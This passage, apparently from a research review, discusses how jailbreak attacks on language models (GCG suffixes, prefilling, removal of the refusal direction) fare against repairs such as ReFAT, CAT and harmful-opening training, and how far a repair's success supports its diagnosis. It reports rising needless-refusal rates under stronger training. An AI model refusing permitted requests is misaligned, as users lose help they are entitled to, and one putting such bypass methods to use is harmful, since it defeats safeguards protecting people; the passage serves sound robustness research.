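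The table covers one model, with 100 requests for GCG, and the suffix figures look noisy. GCG's success rate against the original Llama-3 was only 24%, so plain refusal training appears to have made the model easier to attack. On Gemma, harmful openings alone reduced GCG's success rate to 2%. Repeating the four-way comparison on the other three models would show whether Llama-3 is typical.

Stronger training also leads to more needless refusals. As Xie and colleagues removed the direction more often during training, the needless refusal rate on Llama-3 rose from 20.0% with no removal to 28.5% at the removal rate they chose, and to 49.5% when they removed it every time.

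*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* argues that both repairs that remove the refusal direction harden a single existing mechanism, whereas a safer model would have several. Its method trains the model in rounds, and each round encourages a new refusal direction that still works when the earlier ones are removed. This fits the evidence that refusal involves more than one direction, but it relies on the unproven assumption that attackers can't suppress several at once.

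### From a working repair back to the diagnosis

A successful repair may be only weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because other repairs might have worked too. If a repair built on a correct diagnosis had a 90% chance of halving GCG's success rate, and any reasonable adversarial training had a 70% chance, then seeing the rate halve would multiply the odds in favour of the diagnosis by only 9/7, or about 1.3. These figures are invented, but CAT's results suggest that the second is not small. CAT does not rely on a refusal direction, yet it did about as well as ReFAT against suffixes. ReFAT's clear advantage was against removal of that direction, which is the condition it trains under.

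Repairs can also work for reasons their designers didn't expect. Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations during training, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) began with the hypothesis that this would spread refusal over more directions. The trained models were slightly more robust overall, but refusal had become more concentrated, and attacks that used a model's own refusal direction worked better than before. The gain in robustness alone would have seemed to support the mistaken hypothesis.

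The pattern of a repair's successes and failures is more informative than its average gain. Qi and colleagues' diagnosis predicts large gains against prefilling and sampling attacks. In Xie and colleagues' four-way table, a model trained on harmful openings remained just as easy to jailbreak by removing the refusal direction, which fits that diagnosis. A general benefit from extra training would not easily explain this pattern.

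A repair can also fail even when the diagnosis behind it is right. Training on harmful openings teaches a model to recover from one kind of bad start, and an attacker can look for another. Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks got past most of the 12 defences they tried, which suggests that attackers often find a way through, whatever the theory behind a defence. ReFAT's poor results on Qwen could mean that the refusal direction matters less in that model, or only that fine-tuning at the published settings had little effect.

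Suffixes that still work after a repair could help tell these cases apart. A researcher could recompute the refusal direction in a model trained with ReFAT, check whether one of these suffixes lowers the model's activation along it, and then restore that activation. If refusals came back, the training would have moved the weakness to a new direction, and the diagnosis would still be right even though the repair had failed. If the model kept complying, the suffix would be working through a mechanism the diagnosis leaves out.
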